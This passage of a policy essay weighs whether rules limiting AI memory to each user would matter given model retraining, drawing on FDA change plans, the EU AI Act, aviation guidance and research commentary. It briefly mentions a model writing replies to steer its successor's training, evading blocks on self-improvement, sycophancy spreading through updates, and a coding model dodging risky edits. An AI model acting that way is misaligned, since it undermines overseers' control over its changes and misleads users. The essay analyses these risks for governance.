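Congress created an alternative in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the law on medical devices. A manufacturer can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks individually and together. Once FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The plans are optional, according to FDA's *Final Guidance*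 (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers.

FDA issued its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025 with *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which it lists as final. The guidance isn't binding, but section 515C is law. If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, its device can be legally "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA may seize it or seek an injunction.

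FDA asks manufacturers to make two distinctions in describing a change. The first is whether software makes the change automatically or people take part, for example by reviewing it. The December 2024 text, which a consultancy reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), also calls automatic changes "continuous learning". The second is whether the change is global, meaning the same for every device on the market, or local, meaning that it differs between hospitals or patients. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* shows that the 2025 version kept both distinctions. Together they give four kinds of change:

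| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The manufacturer retrains a model and sends it to every hospital | The manufacturer retrains a model for one hospital |
| Automatic | Software learns from all the devices and updates them all | A bedside device adapts to its own patient |

If chatbots were medical devices, OpenAI's model releases would count as global, manual updates. Cursor's five-hour cycle would be global and at least partly automatic. The FDA will consider plans for updates that are global or local, manual or automatic, at any frequency from less than once a year to continuous.

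The second distinction concerns where a change takes effect, while the similar one in a per-user memory rule concerns where the lesson came from. A manufacturer could train a model on data from 50 hospitals and install it in only one. The FDA would call that a local change, although it is also pooled learning.

### A retrained monitor and an adaptive one

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan requires the new model's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) to stay within a set margin of the original's.

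FDA doesn't specify the numbers, so suppose the original model detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. If the retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and the tests show that it detects at least 88% of emergencies, the manufacturer can release it everywhere without asking FDA again. The manufacturer still has to update the labelling, tell users and keep a record.

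An unplanned improvement can need more scrutiny than a planned one. In a second version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer would need a new authorisation to advertise this ability, because the plan had no method for testing predictions.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version. The comparison with the original guards against slow drift, which Composer's test could miss. If every retraining lowered sensitivity by one percentage point, the third new version would have 87% sensitivity and fail, even though it was only one point below the second.

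The manufacturer must also keep its test data away from the people and software developing the model. FDA asks how the manufacturer would detect someone maliciously adding training data, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

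The monitor could learn what is normal for its patient and adjust its own alarm threshold. FDA's examples don't include such a device, but its guidance covers devices that learn continuously. The manufacturer would describe the change as automatic and local, and explain which patient characteristics justify it. FDA also suggests limiting automatic changes. For example, the manufacturer might let the threshold move by up to 10% in either direction, test the monitor across that range, and program it to reject larger adjustments.

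FDA would then be authorising a range of behaviour. The manufacturer tests the exact version of the retrained monitor's model that hospitals will use, but for the adaptive monitor it tests the method of adaptation, and nobody tests each patient's version before the monitor starts using it.

FDA gives an example of a local change to software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains the software for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the relevant sites. The manufacturer needs no new authorisation if it follows its plan, but it does if it has to judge the model against a different standard of correct treatment from the one in the plan.

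A per-user memory rule would not restrict the adaptive monitor or a ventilator model trained only on its own site's patients, because neither transfers what it learns to anyone else. The FDA regulates both because a bad local change can still injure a patient.

### Generative AI in medicine

These plans suit devices with a narrow purpose and a measurable result. FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A chatbot developer that planned to "improve answers by training on conversations" would have trouble following that recommendation, because it doesn't know in advance how the conversations will change the model.

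FDA staff said in the 2025 webinar that the guidance applies to generative AI devices but has no recommendations specific to them. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that draft guidance is among the agency's priorities for the year to September 2027. FDA also aims to finish its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been a draft since January 2025.

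Other regulators may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting them.

### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's introductory notes describe adaptiveness as an ability to learn that lets the system change while in use. Because of the word "may", the Act also covers systems whose weights stay fixed, so a developer can't avoid it by switching off learning in use.

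The rules on changes apply mainly to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

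Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a company could plan for its credit-scoring system to keep learning from repayments, with limits on its error rates. Changes within the plan would need no new assessment, but the company would need one if it started selling the system for screening job applicants, because the purpose would be different.

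This resembles the American approach, but often with less outside scrutiny. The FDA must authorise a device manufacturer's plan. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems on its list of sensitive uses, including credit scoring, carry out the assessment themselves.

The Act also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. The bank in Perdomo and colleagues' example has this problem, because its interest rates help cause the defaults it predicts.

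It is less clear whether this duty applies if the bank's supplier retrains the model every three months. The Act's introductory notes describe continued learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which doesn't fit a model that stays fixed between releases. However, providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence future inputs. The Act can therefore cover both periodic retraining and learning in use, but through different provisions.

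Under the Act's original timetable, most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary chatbot that helps programmers isn't high-risk under the Act, so these duties wouldn't apply to the conversation in Lyon on either timetable.

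### When is a retrained model a new model?

Different rules, in force since August 2025, apply to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. In guidelines published that July, the Commission explained when further training produces a new model. It counts a model's life from the start of its large initial training run and includes anything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. If OpenAI trains an existing model further on a million users' conversations, the result is therefore legally the same model, whereas starting again with a new large training run produces a new one.

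A developer that updates the same model must still keep its technical documentation up to date, and developers of the most capable models must also continue to assess and reduce serious risks.

The Commission applies a different test when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Most companies that adapt a model to their own work would use far less.

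These tests depend on who does the training and how much computation they use, not on whether the data comes from users. A developer could train its model on data from every user without legally creating a new model, while another company could create one using only public documents.

### Frozen models in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken the most cautious approach to learning in use. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance, not law, covers models that learn offline and are frozen when EASA approves them, but not models that learn in operation. A manufacturer could still seek approval for such a model, but it would have no agreed method for showing that the model was safe. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal specifications for AI.

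Offline retraining fits existing practice much better than learning in use does. A retrained model is a change to an approved design, and aviation rules classify such changes as minor or major, with closer scrutiny for major ones.

Suppose a manufacturer makes a system that warns pilots about obstacles on the runway. It could collect recordings from every airline that uses the system, retrain the model in its laboratory, get the new version approved and install it on every aircraft. That would be pooled learning with strict control over releases. A system that adjusted itself to the camera on one aircraft would fall outside the guidance, even if what it learned never reached another aircraft. A per-user memory rule would allow the second system and, in its broad version, forbid the first.

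### Does regulation assume a finished product?

Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that some approaches to AI regulation treat a model as a finished product with fixed abilities, and that these approaches might stop working if models could learn substantially from everyday use. Wilf-Townsend calls this speculative, since continual learning might never arrive or might amount to no more than better memory.

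One difficulty is deciding which models to regulate. The AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training computation as a rough measure of a model's capability. That measure becomes less reliable if the model gains abilities after release. SB 53 partly allows for this by adding a developer's later training to the original run. It would therefore count periodic retraining, but perhaps not what a model learns while a customer uses it.

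Audits could also become outdated. A developer might test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon and find that it can't. A pharmaceutical company or university laboratory might then use the model in ways that slowly, and perhaps accidentally, give it that ability. Users might also gradually weaken the developer's safeguards.

EASA's guidance fits the argument well because it covers only models that are finished when they enter service. FDA's plans and the AI Act's exemption for planned changes don't fit it, since both allow products to change. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might eventually control how developers let their models change, and FDA already does this for medical devices.

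That approach doesn't fully address chatbots, where the most important changes may be ones that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so the update would have passed under a plan based on the same tests. The FDA's advice to assess the combined effect of changes might have helped, but only if someone had checked for sycophancy.

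The argument also concerns responsibility. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may know much less than the developer about how to prevent it. Rules that focus on the developer's conduct would not cover what happened after release.

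Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and pricing life and health insurance counts as a high-risk use. But an insurance agent who only used the product, and didn't know it was changing, seems unlikely to carry out a provider's assessment. It seems more practical to give those duties to the software company, which sold a product that could learn.

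Responsibility is easier to assign with periodic retraining. The developer chooses the data, runs the training and decides whether to release the result, so it has both the expertise and the control. If the Lyon programmer's lie reaches someone in Osaka through a new model, the developer will have had a chance to stop it.

Wilf-Townsend's concern therefore applies most strongly to learning that stays with one customer. If models develop according to how each person uses them, there will be "at least as many models as there are users", so a million users would mean at least a million models for regulators to inspect. A developer that pooled lessons from all users and released a new model each quarter would give regulators only four a year, though a fault in any of them would spread to more users.

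A per-user memory rule that allowed personal weights could thus make auditing harder. Regulators might respond by monitoring each person's version, which Wilf-Townsend warns could harm privacy. The problem is smaller if personal learning consists only of notes, as it mostly does now, because the underlying model stays the same and people can read the notes.

### Does it matter whose experience the model learned from?

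Under both FDA policy and the AI Act's high-risk rules, it matters whether the manufacturer or provider planned a change and whether the product still meets its requirements afterwards. Treatment under the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models depends on who does the training, while treatment under EASA's guidance depends on whether learning stops before approval. FDA also asks which devices a change will affect, although a local change can still need authorisation.

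None of these rules depends on whether a model learned from other users. Suppose the manufacturer of the intensive-care monitor retrains two copies of its model, one on recordings from hospitals that use the monitor and the other on similar recordings from hospitals that have never used it. Only the first model has learned from users. If both sets of recordings met the plan's requirements and both models passed the same tests, FDA's guidance would give no reason to treat the models differently.

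The source of the data matters in other ways. The FDA wants training data to represent the patients a device will serve, so recordings from a single hospital might not be enough, and drawing on many people's experience can count in favour of a change to a device. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider where their data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. Providers of general-purpose models must also disclose, in a public summary of training content, whether the model learned from users. But these requirements concern data quality and disclosure, and a developer can meet them and still pool what it learns.

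Privacy law can stop a company from using people's conversations without a proper legal basis, as Scatter Lab found in South Korea. But once the company has that basis, privacy law doesn't generally stop it from using a harmless lesson from one customer, such as the name of a library setting, to help others.

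## Does retraining make a per-user memory rule symbolic?

A per-user memory rule would restrict something that is now mostly legal, but it would be symbolic if developers could get the same result by another permitted route at little extra cost. The argument that retraining is such a route has five steps:

1. Pooled learning is any process by which experience with some users changes how the system behaves towards others.
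2. Retraining on conversations is such a process, because the new weights depend on some users' conversations and serve everyone.
3. A rule that restricts only memory permits retraining.
4. Pooled learning therefore continues under the rule.
5. The rule exists to prevent pooled learning, so it fails.

Steps 1 to 4 hold for a rule that covers only memory. Models trained on some people's conversations gave other people better answers, and the GPT-4o update probably spread flattery in the same way. Step 5 is doubtful, because lawmakers would object mainly to what pooled learning might lead to, such as faster capability gains or a fault in every copy, and retraining might not have the same effects.

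The definition in step 1 is also very broad. It covers an engineer reading one complaint and correcting a help page that the model consults, because experience with one user has then changed the answers that others get. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on how governments describe AI agents, argues instead that an agent with a memory and fixed weights isn't learning in any machine-learning sense. It adds that official frameworks that call this learning could require re-certification of a system that "has not changed at all".

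On that definition, retraining counts as learning and a live shared memory doesn't. A ban on "pooled learning" would then forbid retraining, which is slow and tested, and permit shared memory, which is fast. The Osaka programmer gets the same advice about the library setting either way, so a rule would do better to avoid the word "learning" and refer to changes in how a system treats other users.

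### A million copies and their successor

The argument is most persuasive when new models arrive quickly and draw on a great deal of experience. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, told the interviewer Liron Shapira that one human brain design, barely changed since the African savanna, had built our whole civilisation. A reader objected that learning within a lifetime didn't explain this, because each generation learns what it can and gives the next a better start, which language models can also do. The reader imagined a future Claude model, Opus 9, whose million copies each "accumulate a week of experiences" that help train Opus 10 a month later. A million weeks is about 19,000 years of experience. The reader doubted that a lack of continual learning would hold such a lineage back.

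Byrnes replied that the story could just as well have Opus 9 choose data to fine-tune itself, and that "it amounts to the same thing". But Byrnes doubted that either version would work for long, because a model that trains on its own raw output doesn't get smarter. It could instead think for a while, write up its conclusions and train only on those, which might work a little. But eventually it would make mistakes and train them into its weights, which would lead to more mistakes.

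Another commenter corrected part of this. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If it trains on a very large sample of its own answers, it learns to predict a 60–40 split, which it already does, so nothing changes. Byrnes agreed, but pointed out that the result is different at a lower *temperature*, a setting that makes a model favour its likelier answers. At temperature *T*, the model picks each answer with a probability proportional to

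*p*^(1/*T*)

where *p* is the original probability. At *T* = ½, this squares the probabilities, so the favourite answer rises from 60% to 69% after one round of training, 84% after two and 96% after three. The model becomes more confident without having found anything out.

A reply to Byrnes argued that this problem arises when nobody checks the output against the world. If the agents do real work, run experiments and have people review the results, the training data contain something new. In the Lyon conversation, for example, the programmer reported that the setting had stopped the connections from dropping. Kongsilp's simulated shopping assistants fit both views, since those that learned from verified purchases kept their gains and those that judged their own work did not.

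Neither Byrnes's argument nor the reader's supports the per-user memory rule. They disagree about how far such learning can go, but both treat training a successor as equivalent to learning in use. If Byrnes is right that mistakes accumulate, they would also accumulate in a model that learned continuously.

Patel reports a similar suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. Patel expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. Diminishing returns make exclusions and opt-outs a weaker limit on pooled learning than they appear. If errors were proportional to *N*^(−0.1), for instance, where *N* is the number of agents, a developer that lost 90% of its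 agents' experience would make only about 26% more errors.

### Learning from everyone as ordinary engineering

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the same arrangement without alarm. Drexler argues that a developer can get better results by collecting data from many copies of a system, using that data to build an improved version centrally, then testing and releasing it. No copy has to modify itself, and each release can be "a fixed, stable software object". He is arguing against the idea that advanced AI will be a single agent that rewrites itself.

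The report's main example is self-driving cars. Tesla was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and the cars learned together through the company's development work. A car that learned only from its own journeys couldn't have competed. With *N* cars on the road, collecting a given amount of experience takes 1/*N* of the time, and the training cost per car is 1/*N* as much. If the developer promptly fixes the cause of each new error, each car's chance of encountering that error is at most about 1/*N*, because only one of the *N* cars encounters it before the fix.

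That last figure depends heavily on what "promptly" means. Suppose a fault affects one in 100,000 of a chatbot's 1.2 billion users each day, or 12,000 people. A developer that retrained and released a fix in five hours would expose about 2,500 people, while one that took three months would expose about a million. The benefit Drexler describes is therefore also a reason to retrain and release models often.

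Language models didn't change Drexler's mind about this. In 2023 he thought fine-tuned models showed the power of an even broader form of pooled experience, though he also saw them as a sign that general-purpose agents might be easier to build than he had assumed in the 2019 report.

Drexler treats retraining as an efficient way to pool experience, which supports step 2 of the argument. But he locates the danger in opaque systems that change themselves, not in sharing lessons, which conflicts with step 5. On this view, a memory-only rule doesn't fail by allowing retraining, because retraining is what lawmakers should want developers to do instead.

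Relying on this distinction has two problems. First, ordinary development isn't necessarily slow, and Drexler expects automating it to bring rapid progress without any self-modifying agent. Second, the distinction becomes less clear as people do less of the work. Drexler allows that "self modification" may be a natural term when new code automatically replaces the old and the process seems internal to the system. Cursor's largely automated five-hour cycle comes close to that.

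### Tests, selection and lost lessons

Those who think retraining and shared memory differ in kind can point out that the successor model is a separate product that the developer tests, that people choose what it learns from, and that most individual lessons don't survive training.

Developers do test new models before release, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results. A memory entry that agents are already using can't be withheld in this way. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends that deployed AI systems keep new information in memory and change their weights less often, with regression tests to check that an update hasn't broken anything that used to work. It borrows from a theory of the brain in which one system quickly stores particular events and another slowly absorbs general patterns.

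But developers can test memory too. *Mi-Memory* (2026), a framework for personal assistants, treats any change to how the memory works as a release. The developer gives the change a version number, evaluates it against fixed evidence, and keeps a record so the old version can be restored. This covers the rules for storing and retrieving entries, and a developer could test batches of entries in a similar way. Retraining can also become so frequent that there is no distinct finished model. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain updates its models so often that the phrase "finishes training" has become "a bit of a misnomer". The difference comes from the checks a change must pass before release, which can be strict or minimal with either method.

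A similar reply applies to the point about human choice. Developers decide which accounts to include, which filters to apply and what to reward, but they choose few of the lessons themselves. For example, nobody at Cursor chose Composer's habit of dodging risky edits, and staff corrected it only afterwards. Jackson and colleagues say that each such attempt "essentially becomes a bug report", which fairly describes oversight after the fact, not selection in advance. If a future model did most of the choosing, as in the story about Opus 9, the claim that people select the data would be even weaker.

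The argument from lost lessons has better evidence. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) describes fine-tuning small adapters on different kinds of preference. Training on a preference for concise answers cut their length by 60%, but according to the paper, the method is probably less suitable for preferences such as accuracy, because adapters don't reliably learn facts. This kind of retraining would pass on the Lyon programmer's impatience with long answers more readily than the library setting.

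However, developers can keep a single lesson. Hillel and colleagues first tested adding false claims directly to the training data. With 200 such examples among 2,000, the model repeated the claims in 93% of its open-ended answers. A user who could only rate answers had far less success. A developer can change the training data directly, so it could notice the library setting in one conversation, generate 200 practice questions about it and train on those. Most lessons get lost because developers don't single them out, and automated tools could make it easier to do so.

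The two methods still differ in practice. Quarterly retraining is currently slower and better tested than a live memory store, and it loses more detail. But retraining need not differ in any of these ways, so a rule that covers only memory gives developers a reason to retrain more often and more precisely.

### Which purposes would a rule on memory alone serve?

Whether these differences matter depends on why lawmakers want the rule. The table shows how four arrangements perform on the five purposes a per-user memory rule could have:

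| Purpose | Per-user memory | Live shared memory | Retraining every three months | Retraining every five hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow capability gains | Lessons stay with each user | Facts and procedures spread within minutes | Skills spread after months | Skills spread within a day |
| Contain faults | A bad note affects one user | A bad entry affects anyone who retrieves it | A bad habit can reach everyone, after full tests | A bad habit can reach everyone, after brief tests |
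| Keep tests valid | The shared model stays as tested, but users' notes change | Every new entry changes the tested system | Each version stays as tested for months | Each version stays as tested for hours |
| Keep information separate | Strong | Weak unless someone cleans the entries | Fairly strong for details that appear once | Similar, with less time to delete a chat |
| Stop self-chosen changes | No limit on changes for one user | Agents choose what to write | People can choose data and approve each release | People set the rewards and software does the rest |

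A rule that restricted only memory would give up some capability gains. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with fixed weights and a shared memory on simulated banking tasks. When the agents learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, their success rate rose to 1.6 times that of agents with a fixed set of documents. When they also received the correct solution after a failure, it rose to 2.6 times, and they solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the other agents never solved. The agents attempted each task four times, so the experiment mainly shows that they remembered solutions to problems they had already seen.

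The rule would remove that benefit between users, but retraining would still spread general skills, which matter more to Patel's scenario of a model that learns every job. In the interview, Byrnes adds that anyone who could build human-level AI could get superintelligence without self-improvement by running a million cooperating copies. All the copies could work for a single customer. A rule on memory alone is therefore close to symbolic as a way to prevent these scenarios.

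Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* gives a more specific reason to worry about capability gains. Alignment may be hardest when a system becomes much more capable between its training and test conditions. The size of an untested jump in capability therefore matters more than how lessons spread. A quarterly release may bring a bigger jump than a five-hour one, but the developer has time to examine it.

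A per-user memory rule would stop only some faults from spreading. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that research on shared memory tends to leave open how to withdraw an entry and how far it can spread. As a result, corrupt or outdated entries can pass from one user to another. The rule would close this route, which usually has the weakest checks. It would not have stopped GPT-4o's sycophancy, which reached users through new model weights.

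A per-user memory rule is best at keeping safety tests valid when retraining is slow. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a model that keeps learning could drift from safe to unsafe behaviour, because malicious users corrupt its data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. If live sharing were forbidden and a new checkpoint came out every three months, the shared part of the system would stay as tested for the whole period. If a new checkpoint came out every five hours, outside testers would be examining a model that had already been replaced. Whether the rule is effective or symbolic would therefore depend on the developer's retraining schedule, which the rule doesn't mention.

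Confidentiality is the strongest case for a rule that covers only memory, because a shared store keeps exact details that training usually loses. However, the rule would not protect the stored logs, which can leak regardless of what the model learns.

A per-user memory rule does little to stop a system from choosing its own changes, since it could still rewrite itself for one customer. Arbital also argues that an advanced AI would by default look for ways around simple blocks on self-improvement. Retraining may offer one. A model that knew its conversations would help train its successor could, in principle, write its replies to influence the successor, and a memory rule would not prevent this.

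### Five wordings and what they would cost

Lawmakers could avoid some of these gaps by changing what the rule covers. Three useful test cases are a developer that retrains once a year on users' conversations, a developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours, and a company whose staff share a live memory. In the table, the rule that requires a waiting period has an assumed wait of 30 days.

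| Wording | Yearly retraining | Five-hour checkpoints | Memory shared across one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use stored memory only for the user it came from | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, unless the company counts as one user |
| Test every shared update and wait 30 days between updates | Allowed after tests | Forbidden | Allowed in tested monthly batches |
| Do not train on deployment data | Allowed with other data | Forbidden | Allowed |
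| Cap one user's influence | Allowed within the cap | Allowed, with a much tighter cap on each update | Mostly forbidden |
| Have a person approve each change | One decision a year | 1,752 decisions a year | One decision for each entry |

#### Restrict memory only

This wording is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector could open two accounts, tell the assistant an invented fact in one and ask about it in the other. Individual users would lose little, because few products now share memory between strangers.

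Companies would lose more, because a strict rule would forbid Copilot's repository memory while still allowing the five-hour checkpoint. Lawmakers could treat a company as one user, but then an employer with 100,000 staff could pool all their experience. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) suggests a finer division, in which people control what the system remembers, forgets, shares or limits to one project, and their organisation has its own controls. A rule could apply to each project instead of each user, though an inspector would then have to check who belonged to each project.

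A developer could also evade the rule as worded by replacing the shared store with a small adapter trained on the same entries every hour. The entries would then affect everyone through weights instead of memory, and the rule would no longer apply.

#### Require tests and a minimum interval

A rule covering every shared update, whether to weights, memory or standing instructions, would close that loophole. The yearly retrain would easily comply. Most of OpenAI's named models, which come one to three months apart, would also comply, but the ChatGPT updates of March 3 and March 16, 2026 were too close together. Cursor would have to give up its five-hour cycle.

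The main drawback is that useful lessons would arrive late. *Learning on the Job* lists among the drawbacks of retraining that every weight update needs a new evaluation, and this wording would extend that drawback to memory. A colleague who needed the library setting would get it faster by asking across the room than by waiting for the monthly batch. The interval could depend on how many people an update reaches, with no wait for a team of 50 and 30 days for an update to every user. Developers would also need to withdraw a faulty update at once.

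Regulators can check release dates fairly easily if developers record an identifying code for each version of the weights and the store. The quality of tests is harder to check. FDA's change plans show one way to agree on tests in advance, though the agreed tests can still miss faults that nobody foresaw.

#### Ban deployment data from training

Excluding user conversations from training is the most direct way to stop pooling through weights, but it would not stop pooling through shared memory. Developers could still retrain on books, licensed material and exercises written by paid experts. The five-hour cycle would end, since it consists of training on users' reactions.

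Part of the loss is avoidable. *UPSHIFT* (2026) keeps each user's feedback with that user. It compares conversations to find preferences that recur, then compresses them into a list of numbers, *v(u)*. When the user returns, the system adds a scaled copy to the model's internal activity *h*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v(u)*

α controls how strongly the preferences count. The weights stay fixed, so nobody else's answers change. This method can make an assistant brief or formal for a user who wants that, but the Osaka programmer still wouldn't learn about the library setting. The ban would also need an exemption for training misuse filters, and a developer could stretch a "safety" exemption to cover much more than that.

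Enforcement would be difficult. A model can turn conversations into synthetic exercises that contain none of the original words. People also publish chats and AI-assisted code on the web, where developers collect ordinary training data. An inspector could plant invented phrases in conversations and test whether the next model repeats them, but Noor and colleagues' models rarely repeated details that appeared only once in the training data. The inspector would have to plant each phrase many times, and the developer's deduplication software might then delete it. In practice, regulators would need access to the training records.

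#### Cap one user's influence

A cap suits lawmakers who worry about planted faults or leaked secrets. A strict cap would require user-level differential privacy. A yearly retrain could meet it with some loss in quality, but would lose lessons that only one person knew. The cap is harder to meet with frequent releases, because someone who talks to the model every day contributes to many of them. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of successive updates add up, so keeping the yearly total at 1 over 1,752 updates would limit each to about 0.0006. More precise accounting allows a larger ε per update, but it still shrinks as the number of updates grows.

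A strict cap would work badly for a shared company memory, since each entry usually comes from one person. A looser rule might require five people to report a lesson independently before it is shared. That would stop most planted advice, but the memory would be useless for a discovery one colleague had just made.

Lawmakers would have to set the cap as a number of examples, because a limit of 1% would permit more bad ratings as the data grew. An attacker could also get around the cap by opening many accounts. And the developer would have to apply the cap before separating conversations from users' accounts for privacy, because it needs to know which conversations came from the same person.

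This wording would not slow the spread of common habits such as flattery, because everyone who contributed to them could stay under the cap.

#### Require a human decision on each change

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay on AI policy, proposes a similar rule, which would restrict systems that can change their own behaviour without a training process that includes a person. The essay concedes that a language model can adapt through memory even when its weights stay fixed, and that systems retrained under human supervision will still improve and could become dangerous. The essay's guess is that a moratorium along these lines would make people perhaps 20% safer.

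The answer depends largely on what counts as one change. One approval would cover everything the model learned from millions of conversations in the yearly retrain, but someone would have to approve each sentence in the company's memory. If 10,000 employees each produced one entry a week and each entry took two minutes to review, the reviews would take about eight people working full time. The rule would therefore be stricter for the memory, whose lessons are easy to read, than for the retrained model, whose lessons nobody can list.

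With a checkpoint every five hours, someone would have to decide almost five times a day, including nights and weekends. The developer would either slow down or turn approval into a formality. A regulator can easily confirm that someone signed, but would struggle to tell whether that person understood what the model had learned.

#### A combined rule

The wording that requires tests and an interval deals best with the substitution of one route for another, because it applies to weights and memory alike. It is weaker against a patient attacker, which a cap on each user's influence helps with. A combined rule might read:

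Before a developer lets records of some people's use of a system change how it behaves towards others, the complete system must pass agreed tests, and 30 days must have passed since the previous such change. The developer must also limit how much any one person can affect the result. The developer may withdraw a harmful change immediately. A group of up to 1,000 people may share a memory without the 30-day wait or the per-person limit if its members can inspect and delete every entry.

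This rule would allow yearly retraining and let a company of up to 1,000 people keep its shared memory, but it would prohibit five-hour checkpoints. A larger company would have to divide its memory among departments or accept the wait. The rule would no longer keep each user's lessons separate, which was the original idea. It would permit pooled learning under certain conditions and do little to slow capability gains at a developer that met them.
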